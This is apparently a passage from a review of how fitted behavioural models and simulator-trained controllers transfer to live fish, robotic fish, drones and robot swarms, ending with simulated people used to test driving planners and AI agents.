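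*Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (Grigoryan, Romano and colleagues, September 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 20 neon tetras swam, one at a time, with four robotic fish that followed a fixed path and did not react. The experimenters recorded how long each live fish spent in front of the robots, behind them, among them and on either side over 20 minutes. Grigoryan and colleagues replaced the live fish with a simulated one and tried 100,000 random parameter combinations for each of several models.

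Three classical models, two based on forces and one on zones, could match the live fish closely, but only 62, 41 and 98 combinations of parameter values came within the chosen margin of error. Slightly different values usually failed. In one case, reducing the swimming speed from 9.6 to 8.6 mm per second and increasing the weight of attraction from 58 to 87, with smaller changes in the other parameters, raised the error from about 7,600 to 68,300, well above the margin of 10,000. The weight of attraction changed by almost half, but these were the closest values tried. A model this sensitive is a poor candidate for transfer, since animals differ from one another by at least as much.

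Grigoryan and colleagues then added a force that pulls the fish towards a preferred position in the group. Nearly 15,000 combinations now passed, and the five closest to the one they examined all passed. This robustness is largely built in, because the program draws the preferred positions from the same measured distribution used to test the model.

The researchers then simulated whole schools with this model, using the same parameters for every group size. Groups of 30 or fewer sometimes failed to form a single school, which the researchers attribute to fish starting out of range of each other. Groups of 40 to 70 always swam in parallel. Larger groups usually did too, but sometimes became a disordered swarm with a polarisation of about 0.1. The researchers had no live schools of these sizes for comparison, and the simulations did not use the parameters that had matched the live fish. In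 the combination the researchers examined, the pull towards the preferred position had a weight of 0.77 relative to alignment. In the school simulations it was 0.0025, about 300 times smaller.

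## What happens when a fitted model interacts with a live animal

In a simulated school, every fish runs the same model and has the same flaws. Two simulated fish that are both slow to turn can stay together because they are equally late. But a live fish may turn and leave before a slow virtual partner starts to follow.

Suppose a model makes each fish settle at a speed between its own preferred speed and its partner's current speed. If two simulated fish both prefer 5 cm per second, they settle at that speed whatever weight the model gives to the partner's speed. But the weight affects how a simulated fish responds to a live one swimming at 8 cm per second. If the model weights the two speeds equally, the simulated fish settles at 6.5 cm per second. If the partner's speed gets a tenth of the weight, it settles at 5.3. Even at 6.5 cm per second, it falls 15 cm behind the live fish in ten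 seconds.

A live partner is therefore a new condition, even if the tank and lighting stay the same. Unlike a new tank, it reacts to what the model does. If the live fish speeds up or swims off in response to a flaw in the model's movement, the model receives input that was rare in the recordings of live pairs, and its next movement affects the live fish in turn. Errors can then build up, much as they do in a rollout. But a live partner can also limit errors, for example by staying close to a virtual fish that strays.

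### A live fish beside a projected one

Escobedo and colleagues tested a model this way in their August 2026 virtual-reality study. A live rummy-nose tetra swam in a hemispherical bowl 52 cm across and about 15 cm deep. A camera tracked it from above, and a projector under the bowl displayed a virtual tetra that the model controlled. The program kept adjusting the image to the live fish's viewpoint so that the virtual fish appeared to swim in the water.

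The model was built from 16 one-hour recordings of live pairs in the same bowl. It calculates a fish's acceleration by adding terms that include a pull towards a preferred speed, a tendency to match the partner's speed, the response to the wall, attraction, alignment and random variation. Simulated pairs matched the recordings closely, even in how long the fish swam between U-turns.

The researchers then paired live fish with three versions of the virtual fish. The first was a clone, which used the parameters fitted to live pairs and was meant to swim at about 5 cm per second. The second was a fast clone, set to swim at about 10 cm per second. The third was just as fast but did not respond to the live fish. The fast clone had twelve one-hour sessions and the other two had eight each.

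Alignment in the table is the average cosine of the angle between the two fish's headings. It is 1 if the fish always head the same way and 0 if their headings are unrelated.

| | Two live fish | Live fish and clone | Live fish and fast clone | Live fish and fast fish that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fish's most common speed | 5 cm/s | 8 cm/s | 7.5 cm/s | 9 cm/s |
| Alignment | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
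| Live fish's U-turns per 1,000 frames | 1.8 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Virtual fish's U-turns per 1,000 frames | – | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Average time between one fish's U-turn and its partner's | 3.2 s | 6.6 s | 2.4 s | – |

The live fish swam much faster beside the clone than it would have with a live partner, sometimes reaching 20 cm per second. The clone sped up too, but only to about 6.5 cm per second, because its other parameters limited its speed. The two were often more than 20 cm apart, and their alignment almost disappeared. The live fish also turned more sharply, with an average sideways acceleration of 9.9 cm/s² instead of 3.5, and visited the bottom of the bowl more often.

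A model that reproduced nearly every recorded distribution had therefore failed to stay close to a live fish. The bowl and the species were the same as before, and the simulated fish was a projection, so it moved exactly as the model specified, without motor errors.

### Why the pair drifted apart

Escobedo and colleagues suggest that light explains the live fish's speed. Live pairs swam at about 5 cm per second in the bowl and about 10 in earlier experiments in shallow, better-lit tanks, and the projected fish may have made up for some of the missing light. This is plausible because Xue and colleagues found that tetras travel further per kick in brighter light. But the live pairs had the same projected background and lighting, so any extra light must have come from the image of the virtual fish. Showing live pairs a moving patch of light as bright as that image would test this.

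The live fish probably sped up because of something that all three conditions shared, rather than because of the slow partner. They swam at 7.5 to 9 cm per second in every condition, although the fast clone's intended speed was twice the clone's. The cause may be the light, or the live fish may not have fully accepted the projection as company. Xue and colleagues' tetras travelled further per kick alone than in pairs, which fits the second explanation. Recordings of single fish in the bowl would help to distinguish the two.

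The second cause that Escobedo and colleagues offer is limited acceleration, which would explain why the clone couldn't keep up. When one fish made a U-turn, the other took about twice as long to follow as in live pairs. The researchers may have contributed to this by smoothing the tracks over about half a second before measuring accelerations. They describe this smoothing as minimal, but a tetra's burst lasts only about a tenth of a second, so it must have blurred the strongest accelerations. The simulations still matched the recordings because the researchers had smoothed those in the same way.

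Raising the virtual fish's speed corrected much of the problem. The fast clone and the live fish swam at nearly the same speed, stayed much closer together than before and kept about the same distance from the wall as live pairs do. They also followed each other's U-turns promptly. Alignment recovered to only about half of its value in live pairs, partly because both fish now turned round so often.

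This success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been, because the researchers chose the higher speed after seeing how fast live fish swam beside a projection. They conclude that faster swimming strengthens coordination, but the live fish swam no faster beside the fast clone than beside the slow one. The fast clone could keep up with the live fish, unlike the slow one, so the improvement may have come from matching speeds rather than from high speed.

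### A virtual fish that ignores its partner

The trials with a virtual fish that ignored its partner show how much of the coordination a live fish can produce by itself. For comparison, Escobedo and colleagues simulated pairs in which neither fish responds to the other. The live fish stayed much closer to its unresponsive partner than those simulated fish stayed to each other, though not as close as it stayed to the fast clone. It was the follower 57% of the time, compared with 39% beside the original clone.

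The paper is inconsistent about alignment with the unresponsive fish. One sentence says it was lower than with the original clone, but the reported averages are 0.35 with the unresponsive fish and 0.03 with the clone. The sentence was probably meant to refer to two live fish, whose alignment was 0.59. The paper also says alignment was slightly higher than with the fast clone, which matches the averages (0.35 against 0.29), but it gives no margins of error for them and elsewhere describes the two alignments as about the same.

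A fish with no social behaviour was as well aligned with its partner as one that responded. Escobedo and colleagues attribute this to predictability. The unresponsive fish almost never made a U-turn, so the live fish could settle behind it and follow.

Alignment is also poor evidence for the model's social rules, because switching them off did not reduce it. The distance between the fish is better evidence, since it was smaller when the virtual fish responded. Live fish don't follow just anything that moves. Escobedo and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar system in which fish coordinated poorly with a projected sphere.

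The researchers still conclude that the model captures the key social interactions. They argue that the clone coordinated with the live fish when the two were close, but lost contact because it couldn't accelerate and turn like a live fish. The improvement with the fast clone supports this interpretation, because the researchers changed the parameters for swimming speed and kept the form of the social rules.

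Escobedo and colleagues define the follower as the fish that has to turn less to face the other, so followers will tend to have their partner ahead of them even if the two swim independently. Their observation that the follower still had the leader in front of it, as in live pairs, is therefore weaker supporting evidence than it looks. The remaining loss of alignment could also come from social rules that are slightly wrong, or from the projection. A projected fish, for instance, makes none of the currents that a live fish can feel from a close neighbour.

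### A robotic tetra in the tank

A robot can give a live animal a physical partner in the water, but its body adds errors to those of the model. Papaspyros and colleagues measured this biomimicry gap, which combines errors from the model, the replica's appearance and other signals, and the robot's movement.

The tetra network trained on Calovi and colleagues' recordings controlled a small robot under the tank, and the robot moved a lifelike replica fish with a magnet. The program converted each acceleration from the network into a target position and speed, and a motor controller steered the robot towards them.

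The researchers collected about 11 hours of data each on the robot with a live fish and on live pairs, and compared both with about 16 hours of simulated pairs. They waited at least 48 hours before using a fish again, so that it would not learn how the replica behaved. The table shows the Hellinger distances between the three kinds of pair.

| Observable | Live pairs and simulated pairs | Simulated pairs and robot–fish pairs | Live pairs and robot–fish pairs |
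|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Distance to the wall | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Angle to the wall | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Distance between partners | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Difference in heading | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Angle at which one sees the other | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

On Papaspyros and colleagues' own scale, the robot–fish pairs were in fair agreement with live pairs on average but significantly dissimilar in heading. The two members of a pair differed in heading by an average of 27° in live pairs, 38° in simulated pairs and 59° in robot–fish pairs. The average would be about 90° if the two swam independently in the open.

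The robot and the live fish were most often 5 to 6 cm apart, which is normal for this species. But they were more than 15 cm apart much more often than live pairs were, and tetras hardly align at that distance. Separated fish also face in opposite directions when they swim back towards each other, which further raises the average difference in heading. The robot–fish pairs moved about 20% slower than live pairs, and the fish followed the robot more often than the robot followed the fish.

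### Model error and body error

The distance between live and simulated pairs measures model error, since no robot is involved. This error is clearest in the angle to the wall, where the simulation already had a distance of 0.23 from live pairs and moving the network to the robot barely changed the result. A better motor would do little to reduce this error, because the robot was reproducing a fault in the network.

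The simulated fish swam at about the right speed, and the slowdown appeared only in the real tank. For heading, 11° of the 32° increase was already present in simulation, and the other 21° appeared with the robot. Papaspyros and colleagues say the robot controlled its direction less precisely, which would contribute to the additional 21°.

However, errors that first appear with the robot can still come from the model. Moving from simulation to the tank replaced the simulated body with a robot and the simulated partner with a live fish. If that fish kept its distance because the network had behaved strangely, the fault would lie in the model even though it showed up only in the tank. Comparing the path the network specified with the path the robot took would isolate the motor errors. The effect of the replica's appearance is harder to measure, and Papaspyros and colleagues think researchers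 could fully measure it only after removing the other two sources of error.

Adding or subtracting the averages also can't show how much each source of error contributed, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This happened with the distance between partners, which averaged 8.1 cm in live pairs, 7.4 cm in simulation and 10.0 cm with the robot, so the robot–fish pairs differed more from the simulation than from the live pairs.

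Half of the data on a robot–fish pair comes from a real fish, so averaging the two understates how much the robot differs from real fish. The standard deviation of the angle to the wall was 22° in pairs of real fish, 33° for the fish beside the robot and 43° for the robot.

The live fish may also have improved the robot's behaviour. In live pairs, a fish's angle to the wall was still clearly related to its angle 30 seconds earlier (0.35, where 0 means unrelated). In simulation the relation vanished within 15 seconds, but in robot–fish pairs a weak one of about 0.1 remained after 30 seconds. Most of this remaining relation came from the fish, but Papaspyros and colleagues suggest that on some measures the fish led the robot to behave more realistically than a simulated fish.

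Some of the apparent model error came from a difference in conditions. The network had learned from fish in a tank of the same size but a different material, under slightly different lighting. When Papaspyros and colleagues retrained it on the new live pairs, the average Hellinger distance between simulated and live pairs fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The average difference in heading in simulated pairs fell from 38° to 31°, closer to the 27° in live pairs.

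The new score is lower than the 0.10 between two halves of the live recordings. Each half contained only seven experiments, so differences between individual fish had a large effect on that comparison. The retrained network was compared with all 14 recordings, the same ones it was trained on. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean that the simulated fish resemble live fish more closely than live fish resemble each other.

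Papaspyros and colleagues never ran the retrained network on the robot, because the new recordings they needed to train it came from the same experiments as the robot data. They expect that it would have done better than the original network. That is reasonable, since retraining fixed much of what was wrong in simulation, but the gap with a live fish might not shrink as much. The clone in the virtual-reality study, for example, still lost its partner even though it matched recordings from its own bowl.

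### Starting a departure and changing where a group stays

Even when live animals respond to a robot as expected, the longer-term result can be different. In *Strategies to modulate zebrafish collective dynamics with a closed-loop biomimetic robotic system*, Chemtob, Cazenille and colleagues (2019) put a robot among four zebrafish in two rooms joined by a corridor. Collignon and colleagues had found that frequent leaders are simply the fish that try to leave most often. A robot can test this because researchers can control how often it tries to leave.

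The researchers made the robot leave for the other room as often as possible. In seven of ten trials it led more group departures than any of the fish, and in the other three it came second. Its attempts succeeded about as often as the fish's did, as the explanation predicted. The intervention confirmed a rule that researchers had inferred from recordings.

Chemtob and colleagues then had the robot lead the fish towards only one of the rooms, expecting the group to spend more time there. The robot led departures towards that room, but the fish soon left again and spent about equal time in both rooms.

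A robot that stayed in the chosen room and swam like a zebrafish worked better. The fish spent a median of 45% of their time in that room and 31% in the other. With two such robots, they spent 63% and 18%. A model of how zebrafish start a departure was therefore not enough to predict where they would spend their time, because that also depended on how soon they left again.

### A pursuit law from zebrafish

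In *Reverse engineering the control law for schooling in zebrafish using virtual reality*, Li, Nagy and colleagues (2025) had more success with the narrower aim of finding out how a young zebrafish follows another fish. They projected a virtual leader into a bowl and controlled its movements, rather than fitting a model to recordings of free-swimming pairs.

Li and colleagues also tested the projection separately from the model. They linked two bowls so that each live fish saw a virtual fish that copied the movements of the live fish in the other bowl. According to their supplementary information, followers in these linked pairs adjusted their speed to the leader's position much as followers in ordinary pairs did, with no significant difference. The same comparison with tetras would show how much of the alignment lost in Escobedo and colleagues' study was due to the projection rather than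 the model.

To find the rule, the researchers made the virtual leader swim back and forth at average speeds from 4 to 8 cm per second and measured how the live fish followed. The result is a modified version of a standard engineering controller:

v = (K_p · e + K_d · ė) · exp(−e² / 2r²)

Here v is the follower's speed, e is its distance behind the leader and ė is how fast that distance is growing. K_p is 2.3 per second, K_d is 0.58 and r is 7 cm. A similar formula governs sideways movement. A follower doesn't need to estimate the leader's speed separately, because it can respond to the leader's position and how that position changes.

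If the distance stays constant, ė is 0 and we can solve the formula for e. A fish following a leader at 4 cm per second settles about 1.8 cm behind it, and at 8 cm per second about 4.2 cm behind. The steady response peaks at a distance of 7 cm, where the follower swims at 9.8 cm per second. A follower can't keep up for long with a leader faster than that. Once the follower is more than 7 cm behind, its response weakens and it drops back further.

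Li and colleagues tested the law on ten pairs of live fish in linked bowls. In one bowl, the virtual fish copied the live fish in the other bowl when the virtual fish was in front, and the law controlled it when it was behind. The Max Planck Society's *In VR school, fish teach robots* reports that live fish behaved the same way whether another live fish or the law controlled their virtual partner.

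The law succeeded in closed loop, but the test was easier than the tetra clone's because the law only controlled a follower while the live fish led, and a leader may pay less attention to a fish behind it. The researchers also had to adjust the law when they showed a live fish two virtual leaders side by side. They kept K_d but lowered K_p to 1.9 to match how far behind the fish swam.

Li and colleagues then used the law to make a drone, a small car and a robotic boat follow a virtual leader along a winding path. For the drone, they kept the values of K_p and K_d from the fish but doubled r and the leader's speed to leave a safer distance for the drone's larger body. The car can't move sideways, so they converted the law's output into a forward speed and a rate of turning.

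The researchers compared the fish's law with model predictive control, a common engineering method that repeatedly plans ahead to find the best movements. According to the Max Planck Society, the two were nearly identical in accuracy and energy use, but the fish's law is much simpler.

The law probably transferred well because it constantly corrects the robot's errors. If a motor responds weakly and the robot falls behind, e grows and the law increases the commanded speed, at least up to the distance r. The robots also only had to follow a leader, whereas the tetra models had to reproduce everything from wall-following to U-turns. The leader on the winding path was not a live animal, so it never reacted to the robot behind it.

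## Why controllers trained in a simulator fail on real robots

Researchers found the zebrafish pursuit law in live animals before putting it on a drone, a car and a boat. Many robot controllers start in a simulator instead, where a program tries thousands of versions and keeps the one that scores best. Some of them work very well on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues cite walking robots, and drones that outraced human champions. But a simulated robot never responds to a command exactly as the real one would, and some controllers rely on behaviour that only the simulated robot has.

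Aljalbout and colleagues define the error in the simulated physics as

G_dyn = average of D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a))

T_sim(s, a) is what happens next in the simulator when the robot takes action a in situation s, T_real(s, a) is what happens next in reality, and D measures the difference between them. The average covers the situations and actions that occur on the real robot, so it depends on the controller as well as the simulator. For example, a simulator that models collisions poorly can still be accurate for a robot that never hits anything.

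### What simulators get wrong

Contact is hard to simulate because materials deform under pressure and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, most simulators treat bodies as rigid and simplify the friction between them. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) ran the same controllers on 20 simulated e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, and on 20 real ones in an arena with wooden walls. The real robots clustered more, mostly against the walls. The likely reason is friction, since the simulated robots slid along the walls and past each other while the real ones got stuck.

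Water constantly pushes on a swimming robot, so an error in the simulated forces affects every movement. At a steady speed U, thrust balances drag, which is proportional to c · U², where c is the drag coefficient. If the simulator's c is 20% too low, the simulated robot swims 12% too fast (1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12). Larger errors occur in practice. In *Simple Models, Real Swimming*, Michelis, Obayashi and colleagues (2026) tuned a standard theory of fish swimming to two runs of a 57 cm robotic fish. On eight further runs with other tail-beat frequencies, the theory's speed predictions were off by 0.134 m/s on average.

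Motors are another source of error. In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded force at once, but real motors take time to respond, their gears have some play, and they weaken when the battery voltage drops. The motor in Michelis and colleagues' robotic fish turned more slowly than commanded, especially at high speeds, probably because it had reached its torque limit. Delays matter even for slow robots. An e-puck updates its readings and wheel speeds every 0.1 seconds and can drive at 12 cm per second, so with a delay of one update it can move up to 1.2 cm before it reacts to a reading.

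Simulated sensors are often too clean, or noisy in too simple a way. The usual method adds independent random noise to each reading, whereas real errors can persist and vary with light, temperature or the surface in view. The e-puck robot has a sensor board that estimates its neighbours' positions. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) describes simulator settings in which each attempt to locate a neighbour fails 85% of the time. A robot therefore waits an average of 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 updates, or 0.67 seconds, for a usable reading. At a failure rate of 90%, the average wait would be one second. Both figures assume failures are independent. If failures come in long runs, some waits will be much longer.

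Other errors come from what the simulated scene leaves out, such as wear, lost radio messages, and safety systems added only to the real robot. The simulated e-pucks were also identical, while the real ones differed slightly in their sensors and motors. Simulated groups moved in orderly circles, but some of the real robots followed squashed, irregular paths. Omissions can also end a trial. Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision-equipped robotic fish reveal how the body shapes* (2026) describes a robotic fish that swam in a Swiss river with a control circuit developed in simulation. The circuit could not avoid obstacles, and the researchers discarded about half of the river trials because the robot hit something or lost its signal.

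### How optimisation exploits the errors

Errors like these do more damage because they affect some controllers more than others. An optimiser searches for whatever scores well in the simulator, and a controller can score well because of a mistake in the simulation.

Suppose a robot has to turn towards a lamp and starts with a heading error of 10°. At each step, the controller corrects a fraction k of the error it measures. In the simulator, measurements arrive at once. On the real robot, they arrive one step late. If e(t) is the error at step t, then

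simulator: e(t + 1) = e(t) − k · e(t)

real robot: e(t + 1) = e(t) − k · e(t − 1)

Controller A has k = 1 and controller B has k = 0.3.

| Step | A, simulator | B, simulator | A, real robot | B, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 1 | 0° | 7° | 10° | 10° |
| 2 | 0° | 4.9° | 0° | 7° |
| 3 | 0° | 3.4° | −10° | 4° |
| 4 | 0° | 2.4° | −10° | 1.9° |
| 5 | 0° | 1.7° | 0° | 0.7° |
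| 6 | 0° | 1.2° | 10° | 0.1° |

An optimiser that minimises total error in the simulator will choose controller A, because A corrects the whole error in one step, which is the best possible result. The real robot keeps swinging from side to side under A but settles within six steps under B. A did better in the simulator only because measurements there are instant.

More generally, a controller's simulated score is its real score plus some error b, which differs between controllers:

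J_sim = J_real + b

A controller's simulated score, J_sim, is its real score, J_real, plus the simulator's error, b, so a search for the highest J_sim favours a high b as much as a high J_real. Suppose 1,000 candidates would all score 20 on the real robot, and b follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The best simulated score will be about 30, although the winner is no better than the others. With only ten candidates, it would be about 25. Testing more candidates therefore makes the best simulated score a less reliable estimate of that controller's real score.

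A longer search does not necessarily make the real result worse. If J_real also varies with a standard deviation of 3, independently of b, the winner out of 1,000 scores about 34 in the simulator and 27 on the robot, which is still well above the average of 20. Real performance falls when the changes that raise b also lower J_real, as happens when k rises from 0.3 to 1. Swarm researchers call optimisation that continues past the point where it helps the real robots overdesign. *Complexity Measures*, a paper on the automatic design of swarms, cites evidence that the reality gap causes overdesign.

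### Robot swarms

It is hard to work out by hand what each robot in a swarm should do for the group to complete a task, so researchers often leave the design to an optimiser. The optimiser needs far more trials than anyone could run on real robots. Francesca and colleagues compared two of these automatic design methods on 20 e-puck robots. The first, EvoStick, evolves a neural network that turns 25 inputs, mostly sensor readings, into two wheel speeds. It starts with 100 networks, keeps the best 20 in each generation and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of them.

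Vanilla, the other method, is more restricted. It builds controllers only by combining ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light or away from neighbours, with ready-made conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. Each controller can contain at most four behaviours.

In one task, the robots had to gather on one of two black areas. In the other, they had to carry imaginary items from food sources to a nest. EvoStick did better in the simulator, but Vanilla did better on the real robots. Ligot and Birattari call this a rank inversion.

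Hasselmann and colleagues extended the comparison to nine ways of evolving networks, including EvoStick and several more advanced algorithms. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five tasks, using 200,000 simulation runs per controller. For comparison, they included Chocolate, which is Vanilla with a better optimiser, and a random walk in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount. All the design methods used the same simulator, with the usual precautions of added noise and varied starting positions.

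In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better, and clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, they were significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The differences between the nine methods also disappeared, so the more advanced algorithms had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

Ligot and Birattari later measured the drop on the gathering and foraging tasks. EvoStick's controllers scored 81% lower on the real robots than in simulation, while Chocolate's scored 29% lower.

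Hasselmann and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A network can represent a huge variety of behaviours, including ones that work only because of some detail of the simulator. Chocolate can't represent most of those, so its optimiser can't find them. The random walk supports this explanation because it was never optimised and its score hardly changed between simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues also take its stable score as a sign that the simulator is reasonably accurate. But the score is evidence of accuracy only in the situations that random walkers get into, and robots that gather in one place collide far more often than random walkers do.

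But flexibility alone does not explain the results. Some of the evolved networks had an extra layer and about 350 adjustable weights, compared with EvoStick's 50, yet they performed much the same on the robots. This may be because all the networks were already performing close to the level of the random walk and could not get much worse.

Human programmers are a clearer exception. Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies and compared each one's simulated score with its real score, using

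error = ((simulated − real) / real)²

The median error was almost 26 for evolved networks, meaning the simulated score was about six times the real one. It was 0.1 for controllers built from modules, a difference of about 30%, and 0.08 for controllers written by people, a group that also includes the random walk. Some of the programmers were free to write any code they liked, so the large drops seem to require both a flexible controller and an automatic search that can exploit its flexibility. Chocolate may benefit from the human knowledge in its hand-written modules as well as from having few options.

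### Reversals between two simulators

A common explanation for the drop in performance is that reality is more complex than any simulator. Ligot and Birattari tested this in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* by replacing reality with a second simulator, which they call a pseudo-reality, that differs from the design simulator only in its noise settings.

| Source of noise | Design simulator | Pseudo-reality |
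|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Light sensors (largest error, on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Proximity and ground sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Controllers designed in the first simulator lost performance in the second, and the ranking of EvoStick and Vanilla reversed as it had on the real robots. Ligot and Birattari had chosen the settings by trial and error to produce this result, so it shows only that a reversal can occur without a real reality gap. The second simulator, the pseudo-reality, is also noisier, which might make it harder for any controller. To test this, they designed and tested controllers in both simulators, and report that performance drops even when greater complexity can't be the cause. In a further experiment, they drew the noise settings at random from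 a range around the original ones and got similar results. The drop therefore depends on testing the controller in a simulator other than the one it was optimised in.

The 1,021 controllers were used to test whether a pseudo-reality can predict which of two controllers will do better on real robots. The table shows how often each simulator correctly predicted the better controller, out of 43,520 pairs. The families are evolved networks, controllers built from modules, and controllers written by people.

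| Pairs | Design simulator | Pseudo-reality | Simulator with random noise settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Same family | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Different families | 51% | 67% | 60% |

The design simulator ranked pairs of controllers no better than chance. Chance also affects the real ranking, because most of the controllers ran only once on the robots. The pseudo-reality did better, but nearly all of its advantage came from pairs in different families, and it was useless for choosing between two evolved networks. It mainly detected that evolved networks lose more performance than other controllers, which is the pattern its settings were chosen to reproduce. The test does show that this pattern extends to many other methods and tasks.

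The pseudo-reality might have predicted better only because it was more realistic. To check, Ligot and Birattari designed new controllers in it and ran them on the real robots. The controllers designed by EvoStick lost 86% of their simulated score and those designed by Chocolate lost 25%, much the same as before. Neither simulator was clearly better for designing controllers, but moving a controller from one to the other revealed its dependence on the details of the first. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* uses this method as a routine check, running each new controller ten times in the design simulator and ten times in a pseudo-reality.

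### A swimming robot fitted from two runs

Simulators can also predict real behaviour well. The robotic fish that Michelis and colleagues tested has a single motor, which pulls two tendons to bend a flexible tail. Simulating the water in full would take too long, so they calculate the force on each part of the body directly from its shape and movement. The main drag on a part, for example, is

drag = ρ · [c_blunt · A + c_slender · (A_max − A)] · v²

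where ρ is the density of water, v is the part's speed, A is the area facing the flow and A_max is the largest area that could face it. The two c's are among five coefficients that the researchers fitted. The other three govern resistance to rotation and two kinds of lift.

Researchers filmed a robot swimming with its motor turning 0.60 and 1.19 times per second, then searched for the simulation coefficients that brought 11 simulated markers on its body closest to the real ones. In eight further runs at other motor frequencies, the simulated speed differed from the real speed by 0.019 m/s on average, about a seventh of the standard theory's error.

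Two swimming runs provided enough data to estimate the forces from the water, but not to fit the whole robot model. Before those runs, the researchers had set the stiffness of the simulated tail by bending the real one, letting go and measuring how fast it swung. They had also matched the tail's movement in air, so only the forces from the water were still unknown.

The standard theory's error fell to 0.027 m/s when the researchers fitted it directly to the eight test runs. It could describe this robot's swimming, but the values fitted to the first two runs didn't carry over to the test runs. Michelis and colleagues suspect the marker data, because the theory uses the slope and speed of the tail tip, and small tracking differences affect both. The five-coefficient model calculates the tail's movement itself, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding noisy measurements rather than from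 better physics.

The test covered only steady, straight swimming at the surface. The researchers also gave the simulated motor the speed they observed in the video instead of the commanded speed. The difference between the two grows at high speeds, so predictions from commands alone would be less accurate. Because the model doesn't track how the water moves, a second simulated robot would leave no wake to affect the first.

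### A simulated zebrafish and its robot

*Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and Zunino, 2025) describes a simulation that includes an animal's nervous system as well as its body. A young zebrafish carried along by a current sees the riverbed slide past and swims to compensate. The simulated fish, simZFish, is 4 mm long and has two cameras for eyes and six motors in its tail. Its control network follows a wiring diagram based on recordings from the brains of live fish.

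The simulation, simZFish, reproduced the known behaviour well, so the researchers tried a pattern that was new to it, in which the two eyes saw movement in opposite directions. According to Robohub, simZFish turned far more than expected. Live fish shown the same pattern barely turned.

After the prediction failed, the researchers recorded tens of thousands of neurons in live fish and found that some types of cell in the model were really several subtypes. Some of these respond less to input from one eye when the other sees forward movement. Adding them produced a second version that behaved much more like the live fish. Liu and colleagues therefore say that simZFish predicted unknown types of neuron, though it did so by getting the behaviour wrong. The second version succeeded with the same pattern, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for another new pattern would be.

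The researchers also put the network on ZBot, a robotic fish 80 cm long, released it in the river and measured how long it stayed in view of a drone's camera. It stayed for 20 seconds when it drifted with its motors off, about 37 seconds when it swam without vision, and 58 seconds with the network working. These times exclude trials discarded because of collisions, which could have been more common under one condition than another. The test shows that the visual circuit can work in a real river, with drifting leaves and uneven light. It is weak evidence of how accurate the simulated swimming was, because ZBot is about 200 times as long as a larva and water behaves differently at that scale.

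### What the two cases have in common

Both models took their main parameters from measurements of the real system, and both tests measured something narrow, such as how fast a robot swims or how long it stays in place. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard theory of swimming still predicted speed poorly after the researchers fitted its only two adjustable values to the same two runs.

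The controllers in these two cases were also developed differently from those of the evolved swarms. In the tests on real robots, the swimming fish beat its tail at a constant rate, and ZBot's network was based on brain recordings. Neither controller came from a search for the highest simulated score, so there was less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the simulator.

Michelis and colleagues did run such a search for another controller, which learned to steer the simulated fish to a target and succeeded in 93 of 100 trials. This controller makes the fish turn, speed up and slow down, and it is allowed to beat the tail up to 5 times per second, over four times the fastest rate used to fit the water forces. The real motor was already falling short of its commands at lower speeds. The researchers have tested this controller only in simulation, and simulation scores like this one dropped sharply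 in the swarm experiments.

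## Simulated people: drivers and users of AI agents

Developers often use simulated people to test machines. They test self-driving software with simulated drivers before using it on a road, and they test AI customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. As with the pedestrian models, a simulated person can walk at the wrong speed in a new layout. If a simulated person reacts wrongly to the machine being tested, the error also changes the machine's score.

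### Planners that match the recordings

A planner is the program that chooses a self-driving car's path for the next few seconds. In the easiest test to run, called open-loop, researchers give the planner recorded scenes of human driving and measure how far its path is from the one the human took. The other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner chooses.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded driving, then had it drive to a series of destinations in traffic. In a town and weather new to the networks, they compared squared steering error with the share of successful trips. Even among the half of the networks with the lowest errors, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where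 1 would be a perfect relation.

Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first usually crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such mistakes can have little effect on the average error. Steering 30° wrong for one second of a five-minute drive adds only 0.1° to it.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from cameras facing 30° to the left and right. Those images resemble what a front camera records after the car has drifted off course. The open-loop test was therefore more informative when it covered situations that a network's own errors produce.

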